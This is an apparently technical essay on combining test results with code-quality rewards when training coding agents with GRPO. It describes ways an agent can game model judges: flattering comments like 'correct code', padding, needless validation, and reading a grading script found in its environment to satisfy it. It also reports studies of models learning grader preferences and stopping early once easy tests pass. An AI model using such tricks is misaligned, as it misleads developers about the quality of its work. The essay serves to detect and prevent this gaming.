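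Many of the pairs came from GitHub commits, and the code after the commit counted as the better program. Paul and colleagues sorted the commits by purpose, such as fixing a bug or improving style, and usually told the model which criterion to apply.

The Themis reward models were tested on five criteria, including one for readability and maintainability that had 1,499 pairs of programs. These pairs measure design much more directly than the Agentic Rubrics results do. The largest Themis model, with 32 billion parameters, preferred the better program in 87.6% of them, compared with 94.3% of the correctness pairs. The best older reward model in the test scored 75.5% on readability.

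When Paul and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version only on correctness pairs, it scored 90.3% on correctness but only 62.3% on readability, where guessing would give 50%. A good score on a correctness benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rate design.

Some judges that write out their scores did worse than guessing, and one had only 11.8% accuracy on readability. Paul and colleagues attribute this to scores that are too coarse. These judges probably gave both programs the same score in many pairs. In training, the quality term produces no update when all rollouts in a group get the same quality score.

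The main limitation is that the readability labels mostly record that a developer made a change and that several language models agreed on its purpose. They don't show that anyone later found the code easier to modify. Paul and colleagues also tested only how well the models compare finished programs, so their results don't show what an agent would learn from the models' judgments.

### How code can flatter a judge

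Suppose the agent adds the overnight service as a separate function:

```python
def overnight_cost(weight, member):
    cost = 25 + 2 * weight
    if member:
        cost = cost * 0.9
    return cost
```

This works, but it repeats the price formula and discount from `shipping_cost`. The agent could try to raise the rating in several ways without removing the repetition.

It could make the code longer, so that it looks more thorough:

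```python
    base_cost = 25
    weight_cost = 2 * weight
    subtotal = base_cost + weight_cost
    if member:
        discount = subtotal * 0.1
        total = subtotal - discount
    else:
        total = subtotal
    return total
```

Kadam cites research that found length bias in model judges, and other research in which reward gains from training on human feedback came largely from longer answers.

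It could add a comment that praises the code:

```python
# Clean, production-ready implementation following best practices.
def overnight_cost(weight, member):
```

It could write an elaborate docstring:

```python
    """Calculate the cost of overnight delivery.

    Args:
        weight: The weight of the parcel.
        member: Whether the customer is a member.

    Returns:
        The cost of overnight delivery.
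    """
```

This docstring adds almost nothing to the names and omits that the weight is in kilograms. Some rubrics encourage such text. In the readability rubric that Weyssow and colleagues used, all five score levels mention comments or documentation, and code with minimal comments gets a 2. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave one program a 2 with the explanation that the code was clear but minimally commented. An agent trained on that rubric could raise its score just by writing more comments.

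Another option is to name a design pattern, a standard way of organizing code:

```python
class OvernightPricingStrategy:
    def calculate(self, weight, member):
        ...
```

The Strategy pattern lets a program switch between interchangeable algorithms. Here the program has nothing to switch between, so the class only adds code to read.

Finally, the agent could add needless validation:

```python
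    if not isinstance(member, bool):
        raise TypeError("member must be a bool")
```

If the only caller always passes a boolean, this check never does anything, but a judge may take it as a sign of careful work. The GPT-5.4 repair that inserted 60 lines, described in the section on small diffs, shows that models already write such code when no judge is rating it.

The evidence for these tricks varies. A training experiment supports the length trick, and controlled edits show that comments can sway a judge. The only support for the tricks of adding pattern names and needless validation is a plausible guess that they look like good engineering.

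### Changing only the appearance of code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's verdict depends on the code's appearance. They took 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, and removed all comments. They then made one superficial change at a time, without altering what the program did, and asked judges whether the program was correct.

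The table gives the share of incorrect Python programs that two of the judges accepted as correct:

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39.2% | 39.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 29.0% | 32.2% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 17.5% | 23.5% |
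| Variable names replaced by random letters | 44.6% | 48.2% |
| Unused function added | 32.8% | 43.2% |

The comment "correct code" had a large effect on both judges. It also raised the share of incorrect Python programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 19.3% to 34.7%. Padding the code with the unused function made GPT-4o stricter but Gemini more lenient. Most surprisingly, random names made both judges more lenient, and in a further test this effect grew as the names got longer.

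Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem. The judges are old models, though, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Moon and colleagues also asked about correctness, not design. A judge that accepts a wrong program with meaningless names might still give it a low readability score. But design ratings, unlike correctness verdicts, have no fixed right answer, so there is little reason to expect them to be more resistant to such comments.

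Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept the code the same and changed the prompt around it. They asked model judges to choose the better of two programs and included cues in the prompt, such as a claim that one program was a refined version. These cues moved judges towards the option that the prompt favoured, whether or not it was correct. In a unit-test judging task, distracting text lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. In training, an agent's explanation also becomes part of the judge's prompt, so an agent that calls its patch "a refined version" adds the same kind of cue.

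Training on a wide range of comparisons may make judges more robust. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a test set that exploits known judge biases to make incorrect programs look better and correct ones look worse. When Paul and colleagues ran their 32-billion-parameter Themis model on this set, it preferred the correct program in 81% to 83% of cases, depending on the language, compared with 52% to 54% for a general-purpose reward model with 70 billion parameters. Themis was still wrong in almost one case in five, and an agent in training can keep trying until it finds such cases.

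### Static and interactive judges for web pages

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) gives the best evidence of an agent exploiting a judge during training, from its work on web pages. Tests are poorly suited to judging web pages because a page can load without errors and still look bad or have buttons that do nothing.

The team's first judge was static. It graded source code and screenshots against a checklist that averaged 25.9 items per task. Functional criteria made up 37.7% of the items, and the rest covered content, visual quality, layout, ease of use and technical matters. The team compared this judge with human ratings on 671 tasks and eight models. The two rankings of the models were similar, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but on comparisons between two pages, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. If ties counted as disagreements, these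 percentages understate how good the judge is. Still, a judge that ranks models well on average can be unreliable on single pairs, and this matters for GRPO because it depends on comparisons between individual rollouts.

A static judge also can't see what happens after a click. The team therefore built an interactive judge, which works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and information about the page, then plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
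2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen and any changes to the page.
3. A judge model looks at frames from the recording, along with the source code, and grades the page against the checklist.

Planning all actions at once takes less compute than letting an agent decide after each step, and it makes an early mistake less likely to spoil everything that follows.

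The team then trained a model with each kind of judge. With static judges, the model learned to write longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour, because this raised its score. With the interactive judge, the length stayed stable and the model scored higher on test tasks. This is evidence of the strongest grade, although the team compared the judges on only one kind of task and shows the effect only as training curves.

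In another experiment, the Qwen Team had a partly trained model write four solutions per task, used the interactive judge to select among them, and fine-tuned the model on the selected ones. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on an internal human evaluation and from 1,509 to 1,545 on an automated benchmark. The team did not report the same experiment with a static judge, so these gains don't show how much the interaction contributed.

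The team says the interactive judge resists length because its reward comes from the page's behaviour instead of its source code, but this judge reads the source code too. The better explanation is that it also has evidence that is hard to change by adding code. If a menu doesn't open, another 200 lines of CSS won't make it look open in the recording.

This solution doesn't work for design. The two pricing functions in the first section return the same prices, so a judge using the shop in a browser would see no difference between them. The closest equivalent would be to have someone change the code and measure how hard that was, which would take much more work than a browser session.

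### Learning what the grader wants

A judge reward can also teach an agent to find out what the grader prefers and supply it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training makes models side with a grader against users or developers. They used four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and had no safety training.

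The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, because it might have recognised a test if a prompt had told it what the grader wanted. For one copy of the model, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy writes comprehensions more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. None of the documents described a model acting on these preferences, so the model could not just imitate what it had read.

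Højmark and colleagues did the same for the choice between single and double quotation marks, and between code that catches errors and code that fails immediately. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more strongly than earlier ones. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others. Results changed much less between checkpoints when the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences, with no grader.

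A similar pattern appeared in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preference shifted the use of comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and by 86 points in the version trained to cheat.

The study shows that a model's coding style can depend on what it believes a grader rewards, and that this dependence grew over training in a single run. It does not show that the code got worse, because Højmark and colleagues chose styles with no right answer and no one rated the resulting programs. The beliefs were also artificial, and most tasks were short.

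A model that follows a grader's preferences would also follow a good rubric, but it might write for the rubric instead of the next programmer, and might stop following it when it thought no one was grading. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model did something similar. It found a grading script in its working environment and added unrelated text-processing code because the script checked for it. Rubrics should therefore be kept where the agent can't read them.

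An agent can guess at a rubric even when it is hidden. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reason about which tests the grader will probably run, write a few easy ones, and stop as soon as those pass. They don't tamper with anything, but the result can satisfy a judge without being what the user wanted. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a measurement.

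### Removing comments and explanations

The simplest fix is to remove comments and docstrings before the judge reads the code. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, this would undo all four comment changes by restoring the original program, so GPT-4o would accept 36.9% of incorrect Python programs instead of 49.0%. It would not remove the random names or unused functions.

But useful comments would disappear too. Suppose `shipping_cost` contains this line:

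```python
    fee = 0  # The carrier's contract forbids fees on medical orders.
```

The next programmer needs that comment, and a judge that can't see it may criticize the line as arbitrary. If the reward also penalizes added lines, an agent would have a reason to stop writing comments. A trainer could instead have one judge rate the code with its comments removed and another judge whether each comment adds information that isn't in the code. Comments could still fool the second judge, but that would affect only the rating of the comments.

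Hiding the agent's explanation from the judge removes less useful information than hiding the comments, because the next programmer usually won't see the explanation either. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld everything except the final patch, citing earlier work in which an agent's reasoning had unduly influenced the judge. Hiding both works best, because an agent can move its explanation into any comments the judge can see. Cursor's model had already begun to leave its reasoning in comments.

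### Judging programs in pairs

Asking the judge which of two programs is better avoids coarse scores, because a judge that would give both a 4 still has to choose. It also fits GRPO, which only uses differences within a group. However, judges can favour whichever program comes first. Zhao and colleagues recommend asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. A trainer can then count a win only if the judge picks the same program both times.

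Comparing every pair requires many judgments. A group of 16 rollouts has 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In a group of three, each rollout would then have one win, so the comparisons would produce no update.

Having the judge compare programs in pairs does little against flattering comments in the code. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested were already comparing pairs, and the misleading cues still influenced them. Reversing the order removes any advantage from position, but a flattering comment stays with its program in both orders.

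### Using a different judge for evaluation

If the same judge provides the reward and the final evaluation, a program that fools it in training will also fool it in evaluation. An experiment by Weyssow and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They had 14 models write answers to 10,000 programming tasks, four per task, and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers for qualities such as readability and style.

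They then trained CodeLlama 7B in two steps. First it imitated answers written by GPT-4. Then it learned to prefer the answers that GPT-3.5 had rated highest over those it had rated lowest. This was preference training on fixed examples, so the judge did not score new attempts as it would in reinforcement learning. Finally, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 10 on 500 separate tasks:

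| Model | Rated by GPT-3.5 | Rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B before training | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| After imitating GPT-4's answers | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| After preference training as well | 7.08 | 5.85 |
| WizardCoder 33B, for comparison | 6.26 | 6.75 |

The measured effect of the preference training depended on which model judged it. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the score rose by 1.25 points and the small model overtook one almost five times its size. The gain was only 0.01 points when GPT-4 judged, and the larger model was still clearly better.

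GPT-4 may have been wrong. Two of the researchers rated 20 answers for each quality, and on readability they agreed much more closely with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4. But the sample was small, and they counted scores up to two points apart as agreement. Preference training without the imitation step also raised GPT-4's rating, from 4.72 to 5.08, so some of the improvement may be real.

GPT-4 was not a fully independent judge either, because most of the improvement it measured came from the step in which the model imitated GPT-4's answers. Likewise, most of the improvement GPT-3.5 measured came from the step that used GPT-3.5's ratings. Each judge may have favoured answers that fit its own preferences. An evaluation judge should therefore be a model that provided neither the ratings nor the example answers.

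Two judges can share a weakness even when they come from different companies. The comment "correct code" worked on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, so an agent that had learned to write such comments for one of them would probably also get a higher score from the other two.

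## Combining quality terms with the test result

Training needs a single number for each rollout, so a trainer has to decide how much weight to give clean code relative to working code. The general formula in the first section adds the terms. Other rules give credit for quality only under some condition. The choice of rule determines whether an agent can earn a good reward with code that doesn't work.

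### Four rules

Let t be the share of tests a program passes and q its quality score from 0 to 1. In the examples here, q is the linter score of Robeyns and Aitchison, 1 ÷ (1 + W), where W is the total severity weight of the findings. Trainers combine the two in four main ways:

- Weighted sum: reward = 0.2 × f + 0.3 × t + 0.5 × q. These are the weights that Robeyns and Aitchison used, and f is 1 if the answer is correctly formatted.
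- Gate: reward = t + 0.5 × q if every test passes, and t otherwise.
- Product: reward = t × q.
- Penalty: reward = 1 − 0.1 × W if every test passes, and t otherwise.

The 0.5 in the gate and the 0.1 in the penalty are only examples. Suppose four rollouts in a group each try to write the delivery pricing function. The first is correct and has no findings. The second is correct but contains a bare `except`, a medium finding, so W is 2.5 and q is 0.29. The third has no findings but omits the member discount and fails half the tests. The fourth is an empty file, which has no findings but fails every test.

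| Rollout | t | q | Weighted sum | Gate | Product | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clean | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct and messy | 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Wrong and clean | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the messy but working program last, below the empty file (assuming an empty code block counts as correctly formatted). GRPO would give the messy program an advantage of −1.12 and the program without the discount +0.37, so the update would make the working program less likely and the broken one more likely.

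The product puts the empty file last but ranks the half-working program above the messy one, because it gives partial credit for tests. CROCODIL's product has a similar weakness, which is why an unchanged function could earn a reward there. The penalty ranks this group correctly, but it has no upper limit. With W above 10, a working program would earn less than the empty file.

The trainer can fix these faults by giving credit for tests only when all of them pass and by limiting how much of the reward poor quality can take away. The product t × (0.5 + 0.5 × q) then gives the same rewards as a penalty of at most 0.5, and a gate with a weight of 1 gives twice those rewards, which makes no difference to GRPO. The trainer still has to decide how much less a messy working program should earn than a clean one.

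### When clean code that fails beats code that works

With the weights of Robeyns and Aitchison, correctly formatted code that fails every test but has no findings earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70. Code that passes every test earns 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (1 + W), which is about 0.64 for one medium finding. The working code wins only if

0.5 ÷ (1 + W) > 0.2, and therefore W < 1.5

The working program still wins with one low-severity finding, which has a weight of 1, but loses with two. Against a program that has no findings and fails only half the tests, it wins only if W < 0.43, so even one finding of the lowest severity would make it lose.

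This probably distorted only a minority of the comparisons in the experiment. A W of 1.5 corresponds to a quality score of 0.4, and even the models trained without the quality term averaged at least 0.77. The same weights would be more likely to cause problems in a large repository with a stricter linter.

If the tests have weight a and quality has weight b, a program that passes every test always scores higher than one that passes none as long as a is larger than b. Partial credit makes this condition much stricter. A program that fails one test out of ten loses only a tenth of a, so a has to be more than ten times b to guarantee that the fully working program scores higher.

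Yao and colleagues used a weighted sum in REAL too:

reward = α × q + (1 − α) × t

They describe averaging the two signals, which means an α of 0.5. Their q is all or nothing, so a correct program with one MyPy finding earns 0.5. A clean program that runs but fails every test also earns 0.5, and if it passes even one test, it earns more than the correct program with the finding.

REAL's 7-billion-parameter model nevertheless solved as many of the maintainability problems with the averaged reward as with tests alone, probably because it soon learned to write clean code almost every time. Once nearly every program gets the quality credit, only the tests separate a good rollout from a bad one. The averaged reward did more harm to a model that struggled to meet both goals. On one set of security tasks, the smallest model solved 59% with the averaged reward and 73% with tests alone.

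The weighted sum has another problem under GRPO, because the quality term still affects the update when every rollout in a group fails. The test reward is then the same for all of them, so the update depends entirely on which failed rollouts have the cleanest code. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will fail every rollout in a group of four about two times in three. A weak model can therefore get most of its training signal on hard tasks from the style of broken programs. This may have contributed to the loss of correctness in the weakest model that Robeyns and Aitchison trained.

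### Evidence for gates and products

An obvious way to try to put correctness first is to lower the quality weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of adjustment in *GDPO*, using mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell.

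They then lowered the length weight for a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model's answers exceeded the length limit, and the answers became clearly longer only at 0.25. The weight sets how much each point of reward counts but not how hard it is to earn, and the model learns to earn the easy points first. Points for adding type annotations are similarly easy to earn.

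A gate that gave the model the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with a modified version of GRPO. However, the share of answers that were too long also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with the modified version. The gate also made the effects of changing the weight more predictable.

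*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou et al., 2026) compared a sum with a product, again for length. With the sum, the model quickly shortened its answers and got worse at the task at every weight tried. The product avoided this because raising the secondary score by 0.1 adds 0.1 × t to the reward, which is zero for a complete failure, whereas in a weighted sum the same increase adds the same amount whether or not the answer is right.

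Their factor is 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length of the group). They chose α so that a typical good answer would keep a positive advantage, since a strong penalty could teach the model to avoid its best answers. Zhong and colleagues adapted this formula for CROCODIL's similarity score.

Neither study tested code quality, but both are still good evidence about adding a quality term to the test result, because a short wrong answer, like an empty program, earns the secondary reward with almost no effort.

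### What a gate depends on

A gate can be too loose. Ouyang and colleagues computed their Pylint score only for code that parsed, so a program that failed every test could still receive a score.

A gate on tests is only as reliable as the tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes training tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the request or expected a spelling mistake in the output. A correct program fails such a test, and under a gate it also loses its credit for quality. Faults in the training system have the same effect. KAT-Coder's developers found that bugs in their framework had corrupted the test results for 6% to 7% of samples, and they reduced that share to below 1%.

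The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a reward in which penalties apply whatever the outcome, and a failed rollout can earn partial credit for finding the right files or passing some of the tests. Penalizing failed rollouts is safer than giving them a quality bonus, because a penalty can't raise a failure's reward to that of a success. But an agent that does nothing avoids every penalty. Partial credit helps with this because a serious attempt that fails can still earn more than no attempt.

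### Groups in which every rollout passes

A gate removes the reward for clean code that fails. It does not control how strongly the agent pursues quality once its code works. Suppose all four rollouts pass and a model judge scores them 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. With t equal to 1, the rules become:

- weighted sum: 0.5 + 0.5 × q
- gate: 1 + 0.5 × q
- product: q

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the added constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor multiplying q. All three rules therefore produce the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34), as would a gate with a weight of 0.01.

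For comparison, a failing rollout gets −1 when half the group fails. The update pushes harder than that against the program that scored 0.90, even though it works and scored almost the same as the others. The ranking may also be due to chance, since a difference of 0.01 could easily reverse if the judge read the four programs again.

The division already distorts training on pass/fail rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a question-level difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick calculated that, in large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement on a task by 1 ÷ √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the agent's chance of passing. The weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. With a quality term, the pass rate no longer limits the distortion, because the scores in an all-pass group can be arbitrarily close together.

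Cursor's developers avoid this amplification by leaving out the division, as their *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains. With a quality weight of 0.2, the four advantages become −0.003, −0.001, +0.001 and +0.003, compared with ±0.5 in a pass/fail group where half the attempts pass. The weight then has the effect the developer intended, and tiny differences in quality matter very little.

Larger groups also help, because their rollouts are less likely to all get the same test result. If an agent passes 90% of the time, every rollout passes in about 66% of groups of four but only 19% of groups of sixteen.

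### Normalizing each reward separately

Dropping the division can make a secondary term too weak to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the required output format. With ordinary GRPO, the model got the format right 76.3% of the time. Without the division, it got the format right 0% of the time, although accuracy stayed almost the same. They attribute the failure to unstable training. Another plausible explanation is that the model could learn the format only when the division amplified the format reward in groups where the calls were equally good.

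A reward's influence on the advantage depends on its spread as well as its weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, showed that when a trainer adds rewards before normalizing them, the one that varies most dominates the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each weighted reward and the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. Suppose half the group passes the tests, so the test reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2. The correlation for quality is then about 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 0.04. If the whole group passes, the test reward doesn't vary, so the correlation is 1 and quality alone determines the advantage.

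They trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO the readability reward dominated, and the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its "translations" was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

To fix this, they compute a separate advantage for each reward and add the advantages. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the Llama translations then beat the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons instead of 35.6%. GDPO, the modified version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues used, works the same way and then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. On the tool-calling task, it raised the rate of correct formatting to 80.7% and accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

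For code quality, this method solves one half of the problem and can worsen the other. A weight of 0.2 now survives in an all-pass group, where the four scores above contribute between −0.27 and +0.27 before the rescaling. But the method also stretches tiny differences in mixed groups. Suppose the programs that score 0.90 and 0.91 pass, while those that score 0.92 and 0.93 fail. With equal weights, the advantages are:

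| Program | From tests | From quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, q = 0.90 | +1 | −1.34 | −0.34 |
| Passes, q = 0.91 | +1 | −0.45 | +0.55 |
| Fails, q = 0.92 | −1 | +0.45 | −0.55 |
| Fails, q = 0.93 | −1 | +1.34 | +0.34 |

A quality difference of 0.03 has made a failing program look better than a working one. A gate prevents this by setting failing programs' quality scores to 0 before normalization, so that both the test and quality terms favour the working programs. That fits the mathematics results, where combining the gate with separate normalization gave the highest accuracy.

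Neither change distinguishes a real difference of 0.01 from noise. A trainer could round the judge's scores to the nearest tenth, which would make all four equal here, but it would also widen the gap between 0.94 and 0.96 by rounding them to 0.9 and 1.0. Averaging repeated scores from the judge would be more accurate but would need more compute.

### Cosine's penalties

Cosine, a company that makes coding agents, has described one of the broadest sets of quality terms in a commercial model. It trained Lumen Outpost from Kimi K2.6, an existing coding model, to write less "slop", meaning code that works but leaves the project harder to maintain. According to Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026), the reward goes down for four faults:

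- unnecessary branching, deep nesting or over-engineering
- new code that duplicates something the project already has
- unused variables, imports and other dead code
- departures from the conventions of the surrounding code

Cosine's reward goes up for small patches, for reusing existing code and for fitting the project's architecture. Cosine grades each change inside a reconstruction of the project, because a function can look fine on its own and still duplicate one in another file. Most of the terms are penalties, and they apply even when the agent completes the task. The description gives no formula or weights, so it's unclear whether a working patch with bad enough code can earn less than one that fails.

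Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026) gives the model a score of 25.4% on Slop-Bench, a gain of 5.6 percentage points over Kimi K2.6's 19.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 25.0%. Cosine built Slop-Bench, which measures much the same qualities that the training rewarded, and a model judge supplies part of the score. The gain shows that training moved the model towards Cosine's idea of clean code, but it is weak evidence that other programmers would find the code easier to maintain.

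It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from the penalties. According to Cosine's *Introducing Lumen Outpost*, the same round of training targeted uncommon programming languages and how the agent communicates, and Cosine reports no run without the quality terms.

Correctness did not fall overall. On another internal benchmark, covering 13 languages, the share of tasks solved within three attempts rose from 48.3% to 53.9%. The score for COBOL, an old language still common in banking, fell from 70.8% to 68.8%. Cosine suspects that its training penalized COBOL's procedural style. The drop is small enough to be noise, but the explanation is reasonable, because a penalty based on good modern code can lower the reward for code that is normal in an older language.

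### Terms that conflict

Cosine rewards both small patches and the reuse of existing code, but these goals sometimes conflict. Suppose `checkout.py` calculates the member discount and a new refund feature in `refunds.py` needs the same calculation. Copying the calculation changes only `refunds.py`, while the better design, moving it to `pricing.py` and using it from both files, changes three.

The weights end up deciding such questions. In the nested pricing function, an agent can change the price per kilogram with four small edits or by switching to the lookup table. The small edits remove four lines and add four, and leave the cognitive complexity at 12. The lookup table removes 13 lines and adds five, and lowers the complexity to 1. If each changed line costs a and each point of complexity costs b, the penalties are

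four small edits: 8a + 12b

lookup table: 18a + b

The lookup table scores higher if 11b is greater than 10a, that is, if the penalty for a point of complexity is more than about 0.91 times the penalty for a changed line. Few developers would have considered this when choosing their weights.

Penalizing only added lines nearly removes this conflict, because the two versions add four and five lines. But the diff term would then not penalize an agent for deleting behaviour that no test covers.

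Docstring rules conflict with both small diffs and small functions. The library that Robeyns and Aitchison built reports excessive complexity and missing docstrings. Suppose excessive complexity has a weight of 1 and each missing docstring has a weight of 0.5, and the long `quote` function from the section on complexity has both faults and no others. Then W is 1.5 and the score is 0.40. Splitting `quote` into four well-named functions clears the complexity finding but leaves four functions without docstrings, so W rises to 2 and the score falls to 0.33, although the code has improved. The agent can raise the score to 1 by writing four docstrings, which lengthen the diff and may add no useful information.

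### What a combination catches

Conflicts between terms are also what makes a combination harder to game. A trick that raises one score often lowers another:

| Trick | Score it raises | Score it can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting an empty program | Linter | Tests |
| Adding needless validation | Judge | Diff size, complexity |
| Splitting a function at arbitrary points | Complexity | Diff size, argument count |
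| Copying code to avoid editing other files | Diff size | Duplication |
| Packing logic into one dense line | Diff size | Judge |

The second score protects the code only if it falls by more than the first rises. In the refactoring experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues, the penalty for excess arguments was usually too small to offset the other gains.

When quality terms are added together, a large gain on one can offset small losses on the rest, so an agent doesn't have to satisfy all of them. Multiplying the terms, or requiring a minimum score on each, makes this harder, but each false alarm then does more harm. If five checks each wrongly reject 5% of good programs, independently of each other, only 77% of good programs pass all five.

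The Qwen Team argues that each kind of check has a weakness. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. A model judge covers more but becomes exploitable as the agent improves. Expert reviewers cover a lot and are hard to fool, but there are too few to score every rollout. Combining tests with a judge reduces these weaknesses, but a program can still pass every test and score well with the judge without doing what the user wants.

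Such a program doesn't have to look suspicious. Suppose the shop wants to give students the same delivery discount as members. The agent finds the line that loads a customer's record and changes it:

```diff
-    customer.member = row["member"]
+    customer.member = row["member"] or row["student"]
```

Students now get the discount, every test passes, and the linter and type checker report no problems. A judge that reads only the diff sees one short, clear change. The alternative is to store student status separately and check it where the shop calculates the discount, which takes more lines and is no simpler by either complexity measure. Every quality term therefore scores the first version at least as high as the alternative, because the terms measure only the current code. When the shop offers free returns to members the next month, students get them too, because the code treats them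 as members.

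## Finding and fixing gamed terms during training

Developers can't detect gaming from a rising reward, because it rises just as steadily when an agent learns to suppress warnings with ignore comments as when it learns to write clean code. They have to look for other evidence, work out which term the agent is gaming, and then change or drop that term.

### Reading rollouts

The most direct way to find a gamed term is to read what the model wrote. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that suggests edits while a programmer types. When its developers used the model, they noticed it misplaced insertions. For example, if a programmer added a `password` field after `email`, the model would suggest the same addition elsewhere but put it a line or more from where it belonged. The developers then read rollouts and found that the model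 judge supplying the reward didn't reliably catch this.

Developers who read rollouts are more likely to find common tricks than rare ones. If a trick appears in 2% of rollouts, a developer who reads 50 at random has a 64% chance of seeing it, and needs to read about 150 for a 95% chance. It makes sense to start with the highest-scoring rollouts, since a trick that raises the reward should be more common there.

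### Tracking what the reward leaves out

A program can count things in every rollout. The most useful counts are of things that no term scores but that a known trick would change:

| Quality term | Worth tracking |
|---|---|
| Linter and type checker | Suppression comments, uses of `Any`, edits to configuration files |
| Diff size | Programs returned unchanged, tests written |
| Complexity | Helpers called from one place, parameters per function |
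| Judge rating | Length of the code and its comments |

The Qwen Team's training curves for code length revealed the weakness of its static judge this way. But a count only covers tricks that somebody has thought of, and it becomes a less reliable warning sign once the developer adds it to the reward.

The Copilot team also collected 19 editing situations where earlier models had failed, and tested the current model on them every 100 training steps. In the two runs that produced the released models, the model handled between 14 and 19 of them correctly, and the number sometimes changed from one checkpoint to the next. A fault that seems fixed can therefore return by the next checkpoint.

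### Comparing the reward with user behaviour

Users provide evidence that doesn't depend on the grader. The Copilot team randomly gave some users a new model and others the existing system, then counted how many suggestions each group accepted, dismissed or ignored. The team also measured how many accepted characters remained after 30 seconds and five minutes, because a programmer may accept a promising suggestion and then delete it.

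In one experiment, the team replaced a separate code-completion model with the new model. Users accepted 22% fewer suggestions, and 19% fewer suggested characters remained after 30 seconds. The team suspected that some suggestions were too short to be useful and later changed the reward to address this.

User data can miss faults too. Two earlier candidates met all the numerical criteria, but when the developers tried them, they found misplaced insertions, duplicated code and too many suggestions. The editor's interface also affects the numbers. Preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22% without any change to the model. A developer who changes the reward and the interface together can't tell which change users responded to.

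These experiments are also slow, lasting between five and 14 days each. The team did 173 reinforcement learning runs while developing its first model but tested only 14 candidates on users. To choose candidates, the team had a model judge estimate from recorded editing sessions whether users would accept a suggestion. Candidates with a higher ratio of estimated acceptances to rejections tended to get fewer dismissals, but there were too few experiments to establish the relationship statistically.

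The team used the same recordings to improve the judge that supplied the reward. Over 24 rounds, an agent compared the judge's verdicts with users' decisions, looked for patterns in the errors and rewrote the judge's instructions. This reduced both kinds of error on those recordings, but made the recordings a less independent test of models trained with the improved judge.

Even perfect data on which suggestions programmers accept wouldn't show whether the code is well designed. A programmer may accept a suggestion that adds a fourth copy of a pricing formula and regret it only when the formula has to change.

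### Composer 2's side effects

Besides rewarding Composer 2 for coding style and communication, Cursor penalized poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also gives the formula for a length penalty:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

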